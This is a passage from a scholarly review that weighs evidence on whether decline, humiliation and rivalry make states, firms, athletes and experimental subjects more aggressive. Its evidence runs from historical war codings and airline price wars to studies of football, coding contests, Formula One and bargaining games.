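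The ranking is also fairly sensitive to such disagreements. If a second historian thought a third of the wars coded as standing were really about security, standing would fall from 62 to 41 and security would rise from 19 to 40.

The usual check is to have several people code the same wars without seeing each other's answers. Their raw agreement would look better than it was, because standing is so common. Two coders who assigned motives at random, in the proportions in the table, would agree about 39% of the time. If real coders agreed on 60% of wars, they would have achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over chance:

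$$\frac{0.60 - 0.39}{1 - 0.39} \approx 0.34$$

That would be too low for much confidence in the shares. Lebow relied on respected histories and gave several codings where there was serious controversy, but neither step shows how often an independent reader would agree with him.

A count of motives in wars can't show that caring about standing makes war more likely either. If leaders cared about standing two thirds of the time in peace as well as in war, the count would be the same.

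### Revenge and declining powers

Lebow predicts that weak and declining powers will often attack great powers, mainly for revenge, and will nearly always lose. His figures give this limited support. By one of his counts, the wars in his data had 120 initiators, of which 24 were dominant powers, 29 were rising powers and 49 were great powers. The other 18, or 15%, were declining or weak powers. Declining powers alone account for 19% of the state-years in his data (a state-year is one state in one year). So they did not start more than their share of these wars, while dominant and rising powers started well over theirs.

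These figures need some caution because Lebow counts 16 wars started by rising powers elsewhere in the same article, not 29. His categories are also sometimes inconsistent. He cites Sweden's attack on Russia in 1707 as an example of a declining power seeking revenge, but his own list has Sweden as a great power until 1711. He admits that historians judge when a state was in decline partly by knowing which wars it later lost.

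Lebow says the wars in his revenge category were almost always attempts to take back territory lost in an earlier war, as when Austria fought Prussia, and the Ottomans fought Austria and Russia, in the eighteenth century. A government could want territory back without resenting the state that took it. Austria's rulers, for example, may have hated Frederick the Great for taking Silesia in 1740, or simply wanted its revenues back. Resentment could also have been present in wars coded under other motives, since Lebow thinks that slights to a state's standing often provoke anger. The share of wars in which resentment mattered could therefore be higher or lower than 10%.

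### Humiliation and attacks on bystanders

Barnhart argues that humiliation makes states pursue prestige harder. If she is right, a humiliated state may attack a country that had nothing to do with its defeat. She considers both public humiliations and acts of disrespect by other states, and accepts that states don't always respond with force. Levy and colleagues cite two of her later articles, one on the scramble for Africa and one on humiliation and aggression against third parties.

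France's occupation of Tunisia in 1881 is a plausible case of a humiliated state acting aggressively toward a third country. France had lost Alsace and Lorraine to Germany ten years earlier, in a war in which Tunisia had done it no harm. The occupation was therefore not revenge, but it could show other Europeans and the French themselves that France was still a great power. If humiliated states regularly behave like this, defeat makes them dangerous to other countries as well as the victor, and easing hostility between the original rivals would not protect those other countries.

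It also suggests that the motive is concern for standing more than resentment, or else that France resented Germany but turned on a weaker target. These are hard to tell apart from the choice of target alone, because a state that wants to hurt its rival but would lose the war may direct its anger elsewhere.

States that have not been humiliated also often attack weak third parties. By Lebow's lower count, rising and dominant powers started 37 wars, 18 of them against weak states. Britain took over Egypt the year after France took Tunisia, and Lebow calls the British takeover the least ambiguous case of a war for material interest. To show that humiliation matters, researchers therefore have to compare humiliated powers with others that had the same opportunities at the same time. The scramble for Africa suits this comparison because several powers could have taken colonies in the same years,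 but they differed in many ways besides their recent defeats.

### Whether hostility builds up

Many pairs of states fight repeatedly, and researchers hold two main views of how their hostility develops. The political scientists Russell Leng and Paul Hensel describe hostility that grows from one dispute to the next, as do Colaresi and Thompson in their work on serial crises. On this view, each confrontation makes another more likely or more dangerous, and two states are in more danger of war in their fourth crisis than in their first. Diehl and Goertz find instead that most rivalries settle early at a stable level of severity, and that disputes vary around that level without becoming steadily more severe.

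If hostility between rivals grows over time, early mediation is very valuable, because preventing the second dispute should make the fifth less likely. If hostility is stable from the start, calming one dispute will do little to make the next less severe. Lee, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) take the second view in *Disasters and the Dynamics of Interstate Rivalry*, writing that hostility in rivalries is stable and shifts only through major shocks.

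Neither view is a theory of resentment. Leng explains the growth by what leaders learn. A government that did badly in one crisis concludes that it was not tough enough and is tougher in the next, perhaps without any bitterness. Stable hostility, on the other hand, is compatible with great bitterness. If one state took another's province and the loser's schoolchildren have learned about it ever since, resentment could be high after the first war and stay high. Ecuador's resentment of its 1941 defeat seems to have lasted more than fifty years without growing.

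### Why more disputes predict more disputes

The simplest evidence for growing hostility is that states with more past disputes are more likely to have another. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some pairs of states may be more prone to disputes from the start. Suppose 1,000 pairs have each had one dispute. For 900 of them, the chance of having another after any dispute is 10%. For the other 100, which perhaps share a badly drawn border, it is 80%. These chances stay the same however many disputes a pair has had.

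| Disputes so far | Pairs that got this far | Share that go on to another |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 17% |
| 2 | 170 | 43% |
| 3 | 73 | 71% |
| 4 | 52 | 79% |

The risk of another dispute seems to rise from 17% to 79% because the calm pairs have dropped out, leaving the ones that were prone to conflict from the beginning. No pair has changed, even though the rise makes it look as if each dispute had made the two sides angrier. About 33 pairs would reach six disputes, and practically all of them would come from the group with the badly drawn border.

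Real rivalries involve the same kind of filtering. Only about 5% of Diehl and Goertz's rivalries have enough disputes over enough years to count as enduring. These pairs probably had unusual reasons to fight before their first dispute, so comparing them with the rest mixes the effect of past disputes with the effect of those reasons.

A better test compares each pair's later disputes with its earlier ones to see whether they are more severe. This removes fixed differences between pairs, but how rivalries end can still distort the result. Suppose every dispute has the same 10% chance of becoming a war, and the two sides always make peace after a war. Then the war is always the last dispute in the series, so any series that contains one will seem to escalate. Short series can also mislead, because even if severity has no trend, three disputes will fall in rising order one time in six.

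The filtering can also bias the evidence against the growing-hostility view. Two states whose hostility rises quickly may fight a decisive war within five years and never become an enduring rivalry. A researcher who studies only enduring rivalries will miss such pairs and see mostly those whose hostility stayed level. The two sides could disagree partly because they are looking at different rivalries.

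An unresolved claim to territory can also cause repeated disputes, even if neither state holds a grudge. It can make those disputes more severe too, for example if a valley that both governments want turns out to contain oil.

### What could tell these explanations apart

Researchers can't tell a grudge from a live claim using lists of disputes alone, because these lists record only threats and uses of force. They also need to know what states wanted from each other in years without a dispute. Hensel has helped build such data. Owsiak (2026) lists a dataset of identity claims between states from 1946 to 2021, which he compiled with Hensel and two others, and a book with Toby Rider on rivalry and border settlement. With a record of claims, researchers could compare pairs of states that have the same type of claim but different histories, and see what happens when a claim ends.

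| Cause of repeated disputes | Effect of one more past dispute, with the claim unchanged | After the two sides settle the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The claim itself | None | Disputes fall quickly |
| Lessons about toughness | More coercion next time, mainly by the side that did badly | Old habits may return if a new issue arises |
| Distrust | More disputes, especially if the rival broke its word | Disputes fall slowly, as the rival keeps the agreement |
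| Resentment | More disputes, mainly started by the injured side | Disputes fall slowly and may move to other issues |

These are predictions about what one would expect to see, and real cases will often combine them.

However, governments tend to settle borders when relations are already improving, so a fall in disputes afterwards might result from better relations rather than the settlement. Studying borders that a court or arbitrator decided, on a timetable neither side controlled, would help. If disputes stopped at once after such a ruling, even between countries with a long, violent history, it would be hard to argue that resentment had been causing the disputes.

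Natural disasters come closer to an experiment, since neither government chooses when they happen. Lee and colleagues argue that disasters are more likely to increase conflict between rivals than to bring peace. Neither side can blame the other for an earthquake, so if disputes become more frequent after one, leaders may be distracting their public or exploiting a neighbour's weakness. A real rise in hostile acts between two rivals therefore need not mean that either hates the other more.

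To measure hatred directly, researchers would need evidence other than hostile acts, such as newspapers, schoolbooks, opinion polls or leaders' private letters from before the next dispute. They could then test whether two pairs of states with the same claim, balance of power and number of past disputes behave differently when the public is much more bitter in one pair than in the other. This is expensive for even a few pairs, and there are no polls for most of the nineteenth century.

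## Evidence from firms and sports competitors

Wars are rare, and researchers cannot assign states to rivals at random. Firms and athletes make far more decisions, often with results recorded in accounts or scores, and some competitions match opponents by chance. Because a fare cut or a gamble on a football field is very different from a war, this evidence can show whether losing ground or facing an old rival makes people take more risks, but not how far they would go in a conflict between states.

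### Firms that miss their targets

The main theory of how firms react to poor results is performance-feedback theory. According to Greve's *Organizational Learning from Performance Feedback* (2003), managers compare results with a target based on the firm's past performance or that of other firms, and look for something to change if results fall short. In the short run, they try only to reach the target.

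A company whose margin rises from 5% to 6% in a year is doing well compared with its own past, but badly compared with its peers if they earn 9%. Only the comparison with peers resembles relative decline.

A target based on past results also moves with them. Suppose a company sets each year's target at the average of last year's target and last year's result. If its margin drops from 10% to 6% and stays there, the shortfall is 4 points in the first year, then 2, then 1. If the margin instead keeps falling by a point a year, the company eventually falls about 2 points short each year. A steady decline should therefore keep prompting changes after a single drop would have stopped doing so.

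According to Greve, firms below target have higher rates of strategic change, research spending, innovation and investment, little of which is escalation.

Studies of how firms respond to performance feedback conflict enough that recent meta-analyses mostly try to explain the variation. *Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship*, by Verver, van Zelst and colleagues, collected 259 effect sizes from 154 studies, most of which start from the prediction that firms respond more when they are below target than above it. *Organizational responses to performance feedback* (2021) examines the variation across 113 studies. *Self-assessment versus self-improvement motives*, by Blettner and her co-authors, pooled 99 studies and found that a firm's response depends on why it chose the firms it compares itself with, and that this matters more above target than below.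 A successful firm's behavior is therefore hard to predict without knowing which firms it compares itself with and why.

Even if firms below target do change more, the changes may not be risky. Kacperczyk (2015) points out that researchers have assumed acquisitions and alliances with distant partners are risky because they are changes. Buying a supplier, for example, could make a company safer.

Researchers also define risk and targets differently, as Hahn and Lehman (2022) show in *Towards a Multi-Dimensional Perspective of Performance Feedback and Risk Taking*. Studies measure either how readily people take risks or how much they stake, and set the target by either current performance or accumulated wealth. A poker player who has lost money tonight but is well ahead for the year is below the first target and above the second, and might respond by playing more hands with smaller bets. In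 Hahn and Lehman's simulations, the choice of definition changed firms' long-run performance and how many of them survived.

Managers of firms close to bankruptcy may stick to familiar routines, as the threat-rigidity thesis predicts. Or they may gamble, because the owners lose the same amount whether the firm falls $5 million or $500 million short of its debts, and the creditors bear the shortfall.

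Data that include only surviving firms can understate how many firms gamble when they are near bankruptcy. Suppose 100 firms are near bankruptcy and half of them gamble. If 70% of the gambles fail and destroy the firm, while every cautious firm survives, the data will include 15 gamblers and 50 cautious firms. A researcher would then conclude that 23% of firms gambled, when 50% did, and that every gamble worked.

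### Weak airlines and price wars

Escalation is easier to study among airlines, because they publish their fares and often have price wars. Busse (2002), in *Firm Financial Condition and Airline Price Wars*, studied 14 major airlines between 1985 and 1992. Those in worse financial condition were more likely to start price wars, particularly if they were heavily in debt.

The likely reason is that a fare cut wins passengers at first, but once competitors match it, all the airlines earn less. Suppose a cut brings in an extra $20 million at once and costs $5 million in each of the next eight quarters. A secure airline would lose $20 million overall, so it leaves its fares alone. An airline with only an 80% chance of surviving each quarter expects to bear about $17 million of the later losses, because it may fail before they arrive, so the cut is worth making for its owners. With a 90% chance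 of surviving each quarter, the expected losses would be about $26 million and the cut wouldn't be worth making.

Busse's result is not quite evidence for the decline claim, because a growing airline can be heavily in debt after buying new planes and a shrinking one can have plenty of cash. The weak airline's reasoning is also close to the opposite of the reasoning behind a preventive war. In Fearon's model, a declining state attacks because it cares a great deal about future years, while the weak airline starts a price war because it may not survive.

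Financial distress does not make airlines more aggressive in every way. *Entry Behavior and Financial Distress*, a doctoral thesis on American airlines, finds that distressed airlines were generally less likely to start flying a new route. *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* looks at mishandled baggage and late flights, and finds that airlines' quality falls when they are in distress. These results fit fairly well with Busse's. A new route costs money up front and earns it back later, whereas cutting fares brings in cash at once and neglecting baggage saves it at once. So a firm short of cash seems to favour whatever helps immediately, even if it hurts customers or hurts the firm later.

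Price wars might also weaken firms. Morrison (1996) notes that the business cycle may cause swings in airline earnings, since demand for air travel depends heavily on people's incomes, but that fare wars may cause them too. Researchers can partly address this problem by measuring an airline's finances before a war starts, but an earlier war may have caused any weakness they find.

A fare cut is also hard to interpret. An airline may cut fares in a recession to fill empty seats. A strong airline may cut them to drive out a weak one, which is predation rather than a reaction to its own decline. Bhattacharya (2017), in *Short-Run Constraints and Price Wars*, lists other explanations, including the collapse of a cartel, a punishment that holds a cartel together, and poor information about demand, but argues that they don't explain why price wars keep recurring among American airlines, which can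 see one another's moves instantly. Records of who cut first, whether the new fares covered costs, and whether fares rose again after a competitor left would help separate these cases.

Joining a price war looks more like self-defence. Busse finds that an airline was more likely to join if more of its traffic was on routes served by the airline that led the war. An airline with an old grudge but no traffic at stake would not fit this pattern, though one with both could.

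### Market leaders that lost first place

Ferrier, Smith and Grimm (1999), in *The role of competitive action in market share erosion and industry dethronement*, found that industry leaders were more likely to lose market share, or first place, if they had been less aggressive than their challengers. A companion study, *King of the hill*, draws on nearly 5,000 competitive actions in 41 industries over seven years. Successful challengers acted more aggressively than other firms, used a more complex mix of moves, and timed them less predictably.

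The leaders in these studies were passive before they declined, so their passivity doesn't contradict the claim that decline leads to aggression. But the studies do suggest that decline and aggression might also occur in the same industry because the challenger's aggression caused the leader's decline.

Studies of dethroned firms, like those of great powers, leave out leaders that fought hard early and kept their place. They may therefore make leaders in general look more passive than they are.

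Palmquist, who summarized research on brand leadership for the magazine *strategy+business*, reports that leaders that fall typically have only a very short time to regain the top. That would give managers a reason to act quickly just after falling behind. The researchers advise leaders to invest more before a competitor gets close, which is expensive but hardly dangerous.

### How firms might become rivals

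Kilduff (2019), in *Interfirm Relational Rivalry*, argues that some pairs of firms develop relationships much like those between sports teams. Similarity, frequent competition and close results encourage these relationships. In NYU Stern's summary, Kilduff contrasts the usual picture of executives weighing current market conditions with "hot" emotional processes that come from past contests.

The theory is about firms, but most of the evidence comes from individuals and teams. Kilduff and colleagues first tested it in American college basketball, where teams defended better against fiercer rivals. Kilduff later found that long-distance runners ran faster when their rivals were in the race. Both results are about effort, and neither shows that rivalry leads to dangerous behavior.

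Rivalry in this sense differs from resentment. Two runners who keep finishing a second apart can be rivals even if neither has ever wronged the other. If close results create rivalry, people at a firm that has fallen far behind should also feel less of it over time, unless memories of closer contests sustain it.

Researchers often infer rivalry from similarity and close past results instead of asking the competitors. But evenly matched opponents have reason to take risks even without rivalry, because a gamble worth a few points is more likely to decide a close game than a lopsided one. If a study measures rivalry by past closeness and finds that rivals gamble more, the reason may just be that their current contest is also close.

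### Football coaches and card players

*Going for It on Fourth Down* (To, Kilduff and colleagues, 2018) reduces this problem by using opinions about who the rivals are. The paper covers the National Football League (NFL), the top league in American football, from 2002 to 2010. It measures rivalry using a list of ten historic rivalries by analysts at NFL.com, a count of web pages about each pair of teams, and the votes of 56 fans who had passed a quiz.

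The study covers two decisions in American football. A team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. On the fourth, it usually kicks the ball away or tries to kick a goal, but it can "go for it" and try to gain the remaining yards. If that fails, the opponent gets the ball in a much better position. After a touchdown, a team can kick for one extra point, which worked 98.6% of the time, or try for two, which worked 45.7% of the time. The kick earned 0.99 points on average and the two-point try 0.91, so going for two lowers the average score only slightly but makes the result much less certain.

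To and colleagues analyzed 35,870 fourth-down decisions and 11,076 decisions after touchdowns. They adjusted for the score, the time left, the strength of the teams, whether the teams were in the same division and, on fourth down, the position of the ball. Coaches took more risks against rivals in both kinds of decision, making about one extra fourth-down attempt every seven games and one extra two-point attempt every ten.

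Coaches facing rivals succeeded no more often with these plays, so better odds don't seem to explain why they tried them more. But the link between rivalry and risk-taking was not statistically significant until To and colleagues also adjusted for fixed differences between teams and between years. This adjustment is reasonable because some teams always gamble more than others, but a result that depends on it is less secure. Rivalry made no difference on fourth down for teams that led by 14 points or more, but this was not true of two-point attempts, so it is unclear whether a large lead removes the effect.

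The correlation could still reflect something else about games between rivals, so the researchers also ran an experiment. University of Arizona students played a card game against an opponent who secretly worked for the researchers. The opponent wore a hat from either Arizona State, Arizona's great rival, or the University of Colorado, which plays in the same conference but arouses little feeling. To and colleagues invited only the 59% of screened students who had strong school spirit and felt strong rivalry toward Arizona State. Before playing, each student spent five minutes writing about the relationship between the two universities.

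In each round the student saw 32 cards face down and could turn over as many as they liked. Thirty cards were worth 10 points each, and turning over either of the other two erased all the points from that round. The higher scorer over five rounds would win an extra $1. The researchers had rigged four of the rounds so that a losing card could not appear until the student had turned over almost all the cards, and they counted how many cards each student turned over in those rounds.

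| Decision | Against a non-rival | Against a rival | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going for it on fourth down | 12.10% | 12.96% | 0.03 |
| Trying for two points | 4.86% | 6.67% | 0.08 |
| Cards turned over in four rounds | 69.4 | 81.0 | 0.68 |

The experiment had 137 usable participants, and its effect is fairly large. Students turned over about 20 cards per round against a rival and 17 against a non-rival. At the odds they had been told, stopping at 10 cards gives the best average score, about 47 points. Stopping at 17 gives about 36, and stopping at 20 about 27. So if the students wanted as many points as possible, both groups turned over too many cards, especially those facing a rival. The rigging may have encouraged them, since it kept the losing cards hidden for so long in most rounds.

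Heart rates rose by about 8 beats a minute in students who faced a rival and 3 in the others. The skin of students who faced a rival also conducted electricity better, a sign of sweating, but this didn't predict how many cards they turned over. Heart rate did predict it, as did "promotion focus", a tendency to think about possible gains more than about avoiding losses. The researchers conclude that rivalry increases risk-taking by raising both. That is less certain than the main result, because they measured heart rate until the student's turn ended and promotion focus only after the game, so turning over more cards could itself have raised them. They also measured testosterone and cortisol and found nothing significant.

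The opponent was a stranger who had done nothing to the students, most of whom had probably played no part in any contest between the two universities. A hat and five minutes of writing were enough to produce the effect. This makes it more believable that employees or citizens can take on a rivalry that began before their time, but it doesn't show that they take on resentment over a particular injury.

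The effect looks much smaller among coaches than among students. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a single football play depends on many things that a card game excludes, and the students had unusually strong feelings. Still, the coaches, who were professionals with a lot at stake, behaved only slightly differently against rivals.

### Programmers at risk of losing status

Rivalry can also make people perform worse. Grad, Riedl and Kilduff (2026), in *When Rivalry Backfires*, studied 16,846 programmers on Topcoder, a website that holds regular coding contests. They inferred rivalry from past encounters. In each contest, the site randomly assigns programmers to rooms of about 18, so a programmer's own habits can't explain why some rooms contain more rivals than others. This is a considerable advantage over the football data.

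On average, programmers did better in rooms with more rivals. But the less skilled ones did worse, and so did those at risk of falling into a lower status category, which the site showed publicly by the colour of their name. Grad and colleagues think that rivalry makes people pursue gains while the threat of a loss makes them try to avoid mistakes, and that these two aims interfere with each other. Boudreau, Lakhani and colleagues (2012) found in *Field evidence on individual behavior & performance in rank-order tournaments* that stronger competition in programming contests lowered performance because it led to more errors in logic, although a small group just below the superstars improved.

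Grad and colleagues' study comes closest to combining the two claims, because some of its programmers faced old rivals while at risk of losing their standing. These programmers performed worse, but that doesn't mean they became reckless, because a programmer can also lose points by being timid.

Topcoder's rules allow a more direct test. After the coding phase, programmers can challenge the solutions of others in their room as faulty, gaining 50 points if they are right and losing 25 if they are wrong. A challenge gains points on average only if its chance of success is above one in three. More bad challenges in rooms full of rivals would suggest recklessness, and bad challenges aimed mainly at rivals would suggest hostility.

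### Racing drivers who won't give way

Collisions between racing cars can injure or kill, so they are closer to escalation than anything in football or programming. Piezunka, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Escalation of competition into conflict in competitive networks of Formula One drivers*, examined 732 races from 1970 to 2014. They counted 506 collisions between two drivers that put at least one out of the race, or about one for every 380 times a pair of drivers raced together.

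They expected collisions to be more likely between drivers of similar status, meaning drivers who have beaten, and lost to, the same other drivers that season. Neither has a clear claim to go first, so each thinks the other should give way.

Drivers of similar status collided more often. In a simple comparison of pairs, the odds of ever colliding were about ten times as high for the most similar pair as for the least similar. The link remained after Piezunka and colleagues adjusted for starting positions, championship points, past collisions and other differences. It also remained when they compared each pair only with itself at other times, so aggressive drivers alone don't explain it.

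However, drivers with similar results probably also drive at similar speeds, so they spend more laps next to each other and have more chances to collide. Starting positions account for only part of this. The link between similar results and collisions was statistically significant in good weather but not in bad weather. The researchers suggest that drivers fight for status only when they feel safe, but rain also mixes up the order of the cars, so drivers of similar speed may spend less time together. The link was also significant late in the season but not early, among better drivers but not weaker ones, and among drivers close in age but not those further apart. A result that is significant in one half of the data and not in the other doesn't by itself show that the halves differ, especially with only 506 collisions in total.

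The study doesn't directly support either of the two claims, because it is about drivers whose standing is close, whichever of them is rising, and it doesn't measure resentment. It is more relevant to the moment when a challenger has drawn level and neither side accepts second place, which a driver might reach while rising or declining.

### From a driver to a company

A driver or coach decides in seconds, while a company usually takes months. To and colleagues suggest that rivalry may matter less for decisions made ahead of time, because people are less aroused when they make them. A heart rate a few beats above normal might lead someone to turn over another card, but it won't last through a merger negotiation. If rivalry affects slow decisions, it probably does so by changing what executives want and which competitors they watch.

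A company's directors can refuse an acquisition, its lenders can put conditions on a loan, and a regulator or court can block a merger or punish illegal conduct. But Boston Scientific's purchase of Guidant was large enough to need board approval, and the overpriced deal still went through. Lenders have good reason to oppose gambles, since they bear much of the loss if a firm fails, but in Busse's data, heavily indebted airlines were particularly likely to start price wars. Loan conditions may do little to control routine decisions such as setting fares.

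Piezunka and colleagues expect their result to hold only if competitors can't respond by leaving, trying harder or forming a coalition. A company can often do all three, by selling a division, improving its product or merging with its rival. However, competition law rules out some coalitions, and a firm with one product may have no other market to move to. Greve applies their Formula One study to employees competing for promotion. Employees resemble drivers more closely than firms do, because they are individuals and can't merge.

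Rivalry could be stronger in business than in sports. To and colleagues point out that two sports teams meet once or twice a year, while business rivals compete all the time. An executive can also gamble with other people's money. Findings about players therefore apply most plausibly to a firm whose chief executive decides quickly and faces little opposition.

Bidding wars could provide a better test than sport. A researcher could compare how much companies pay when the competing bidder is an old rival and when it is a stranger, matching the cases on the target's value and the bidders' resources. Even then, old rivals may want the same target because they are in the same business, which would push up the price without any hostility. The researcher would therefore need board papers showing how much the directors thought the target was worth before the bidding began, and whether they raised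 that figure only after the rival appeared.

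## Experiments with people

Records of wars and price wars can't show what the same competitor would have done if it had not been losing ground. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by randomly assigning people to decline or face a threat. To and colleagues did something similar with rivalry by varying the hat that a card player's opponent wore. Other researchers have done it with shifts in power, the threat of losing status and the fear of attack, mostly using small sums of money and strangers.

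### Bargaining with someone who will soon be stronger

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, a University of Nottingham discussion paper, turned the commitment problem into a game for 470 students in Nanjing. Each session had 20 rounds. In most versions, the computer formed new pairs for every round and chose one student in each pair to be the rising player and the other the declining player. A round went like this:

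1. The rising player divides 10 tokens between the two of them and announces a plan for dividing another 10 in the second stage. The plan is not binding.
2. The declining player accepts or fights. A fight costs each player 5 tokens and ends the round, and the declining player has an 80% chance of winning all 20 tokens.
3. If the declining player accepted, the rising player divides the second 10 tokens. The declining player can still fight for all 20, but now has only a 30% chance of winning.

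The declining player earns an average of 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens by fighting in the first stage. The rising player can hand over at most 10 tokens in that stage and has no reason to give any in the next. Game theory therefore predicts that the declining player will always attack immediately, although both would do better if the rising player could make a binding promise of 12 tokens.

In the experiment, declining players attacked at once 56.6% of the time. Abbink and colleagues also changed one feature of the game at a time:

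| Version | Predicted attack rate | Actual attack rate | After an offer of all 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 100% | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| Declining player starts with a 70% chance | 0% | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| Second-stage plan is binding | 0% | 44.3% | – |
| Players can chat for two minutes first | 100% | 28.9% | 23.1% |
| Same partner and role in all 20 rounds | 100% | 37.4% | 32.5% |
| Fight costs 9 tokens each | 0% | 26.8% | 7.8% |
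| Fight costs 1 token each | 100% | 71.8% | 65.2% |

The commitment problem did arise in the basic game, where rising players who reached the second stage handed over less than half a token on average. Declining players seem to have expected this, since the announced plans had no detectable effect on whether they attacked.

But the differences between versions are much smaller than the theory predicts. A fight gave declining players a 20% chance of losing 5 tokens, so some may have accepted 10 tokens because they disliked risk. Others may have thought 10 out of 20 was fair. Where theory predicts peace, fighting happened partly because rising players offered too little. Even when their plans were binding, 42.2% of their offers totaled less than 11 tokens, and declining players attacked after 59.8% of those. Declining players also attacked after 31.8% of the more generous offers, which the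 theory doesn't explain.

### A longer future

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley tested Fearon's model with 72 students. In each period, the rising player proposes how to divide one point, worth $1. If the declining player rejects the offer, both lose 0.2 points and a lottery gives one of them the whole point in that period and every later period. The declining player's chance of winning the lottery is 70% in the first period and 30% after that.

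Tingley varied how long the game was likely to last. Half the students played a long version, with a 70% chance of continuing after each period and an average length of 3.3 periods. The other half played a short version, with a 30% chance of continuing and an average length of 1.4 periods. In the long version, fighting at once is worth about 2.1 points to the declining player. Accepting is worth at most 1.6, even if the rising player gives away the whole first point, because later offers will be poor. In the short version, fighting is worth 0.8 and accepting is worth up to 1.1. The model therefore predicts that declining players will always fight in the long version and never in the short one.

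Students played every opponent in their session once, then played them all again. The first time, they rejected about the same share of first-period offers in both versions (54% in the long one and 55% in the short one). The second time, they rejected 63% in the long version and 51% in the short one, a difference that just misses significance at the 5% level. The gap was clearer for offers of at least 0.7 points, with 61% rejected in the long version and 35% in the short one. As in Nanjing, many rising players offered too little to secure peace. In the short version they needed to offer about 0.73, but even the second time they offered only 0.63 on average.

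The growing gap suggests that players had to learn the logic of preventive war. In a separate test, the rejection rate was 9 percentage points higher among students who had heard a lecture on repeated games than among students who hadn't heard it yet, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Tingley's result seems to conflict with the Nanjing experiment, where playing 20 rounds with the same partner reduced attacks. In Nanjing, however, each round began with the declining player strong again, so a pair could develop a habit of sharing. Tingley's declining players never recovered their strength, so more periods only gave them more to lose. A lasting shift in power between two states is more like Tingley's game.

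Neither experiment includes a version in which the balance of power stays the same, which is needed to test the claim about decline. Abbink and colleagues attribute the difference between the first two rows of the table to a larger shift in power, but the declining player also started out stronger in the basic game. A cleaner test would keep the stronger player's chance of winning at 80% in both stages. Theory predicts peace in that case, because the weaker player would still have to pay in the second stage.

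Fighting also took away a smaller share of the stakes in Tingley's long version. The loss of 0.2 points was about 6% of what players could expect to divide over a whole game, compared with 14% in the short version. The Nanjing students fought more when they had less to lose by fighting, so Tingley's players might have fought more in the long version even without a shift in power.

### Officials who imagine losing face

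In *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, Renshon (2015) tested whether the threat of losing status makes people persist with a failing course of action. He recruited 77 people from a Harvard programme for senior officials, mostly colonels, officers just below that rank and their civilian equivalents. He compared them with 64 people of similar age, sex and education from the Boston area.

Each participant first wrote a short essay on one of three randomly assigned topics: how they might lose status among their colleagues, how they might gain it, or what they did on a typical working day. They then played the "Island Game", starting with half an island and 100 soldiers, each worth 10 cents. Every turn they could stop and keep the value of their remaining soldiers, or commit up to 15 of them to try to take more land. Capturing the whole island would win $200. Renshon rigged the game so that players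 lost land every turn they kept going, and nobody won the prize.

The essay about losing status made people feel lower in status and value status more. They also used somewhat more soldiers on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Renshon measured participants' power partly by how many people they had managed and partly by how powerful they felt. His main result is that after the essay about losing status, people with little power spent more than average and people with a lot of power spent less. After the neutral essay, power made no detectable difference. He concludes that power protects people against the effects of a threat to their status.

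That conclusion is less secure than the random assignment suggests, because Renshon randomized the essays but not how much power people had. Powerful people may differ in other ways, such as confidence or experience of setbacks, that help them cope with a threat. Renshon adjusted for anxiety, mood, age and several other traits, but other differences could remain. The groups were also small, with about 26 officials per essay.

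"Escalation of commitment", the usual name for continuing to invest in something that is failing, also differs from escalation against a rival. Players in the Island Game lost their own money, and their opponent (actually a computer) had done nothing to threaten their standing at work. So the experiment is better evidence about why a leader might persist with a losing war than about why a leader might start one.

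Renshon suggests that leaders of declining states may feel weak and so be especially vulnerable to threats to their status. But his measures concern power over other people at work and in daily life. A president can command a million soldiers and still feel weak next to a rival state, and it isn't clear which kind of power would matter more.

### Striking first out of fear or spite

In the bargaining games, the rising player could not attack, so any fear that led the declining player to attack was fear of the peace that would otherwise follow, not of a war. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, studied fear of attack with a game that involves no decline.

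In an experiment by Simunovic and colleagues, two players each got 1,500 yen and had a minute in which they could attack by pushing a button. The first to attack paid 100 yen, and the other lost 1,000 yen and could no longer attack. If neither attacked, both kept all their money. Attacking could never earn a player money, so a player who attacked was presumably either afraid of being attacked or wanted the other to have less. To separate these motives, the researchers compared the game with a version in which only one player had a button. About half the players attacked when both could, but only one in 26 did when the opponent had no button.

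This is good evidence that most of the attackers were afraid, though with only 26 people the true rate of attack in the one-sided version could be as high as about 20%. Their fear may have been rational. Simunovic's thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, describes staying passive as the choice that maximizes a player's benefit, but that is true only if the opponent is unlikely to attack. Suppose the opponent will attack with probability $q$ and both players are equally fast. Staying passive then costs $1000q$ yen on average and attacking costs $100 + 450q$, so attacking is better once $q$ is above 18%. About half the players attacked, so anyone who expected this was right to attack too.

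Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, repeated the two-sided game with 176 students and halved the damage to 500 yen. This raised the threshold to 33%, and only 19.3% of players attacked. The experimenters had grouped players by which painter they preferred, and players were no more likely to attack someone from the other group than someone from their own.

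After the game, attackers reported more worry than other players did that the other player would press the button first. Only 5 of the 34 attackers said they would be happier with a successful attack than with peace. Another 12 said they would be equally happy with either. Those 12 are harder to classify as purely fearful, because a successful attack left them 100 yen poorer and harming the other player may have made up for the loss.

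### Grudges in the laboratory

The players in Simunovic and colleagues' games had no history with each other, so the games can't show whether past harm makes people attack. In *What Makes People Go to War?*, Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk (2015) studied both retaliation and first strikes in a conflict between groups. Earlier experiments had shown that such conflicts make people do more for their own group, but had not found what reliably makes them want to hurt the other group. Böhm and colleagues provoked that aggression, and attributed both retaliation and first strikes to defensive intentions.

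Retaliation can discourage the next attack, so it is weak evidence of resentment. The second stage of the Nanjing game comes closer to isolating resentment. In the basic game, fighting at that stage lost the declining player tokens on average, and the pair was about to split up, so it could not deter a later attack by the same opponent. Declining players still fought 11% of the time, almost always when they had been offered less than half of the 20 tokens.

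Some players may have wanted to punish an unfair opponent. But a player who felt entitled to half could also have been gambling to get it back, as prospect theory predicts for someone facing a loss. Researchers could distinguish these motives by letting players destroy the opponent's tokens with no chance of winning any.

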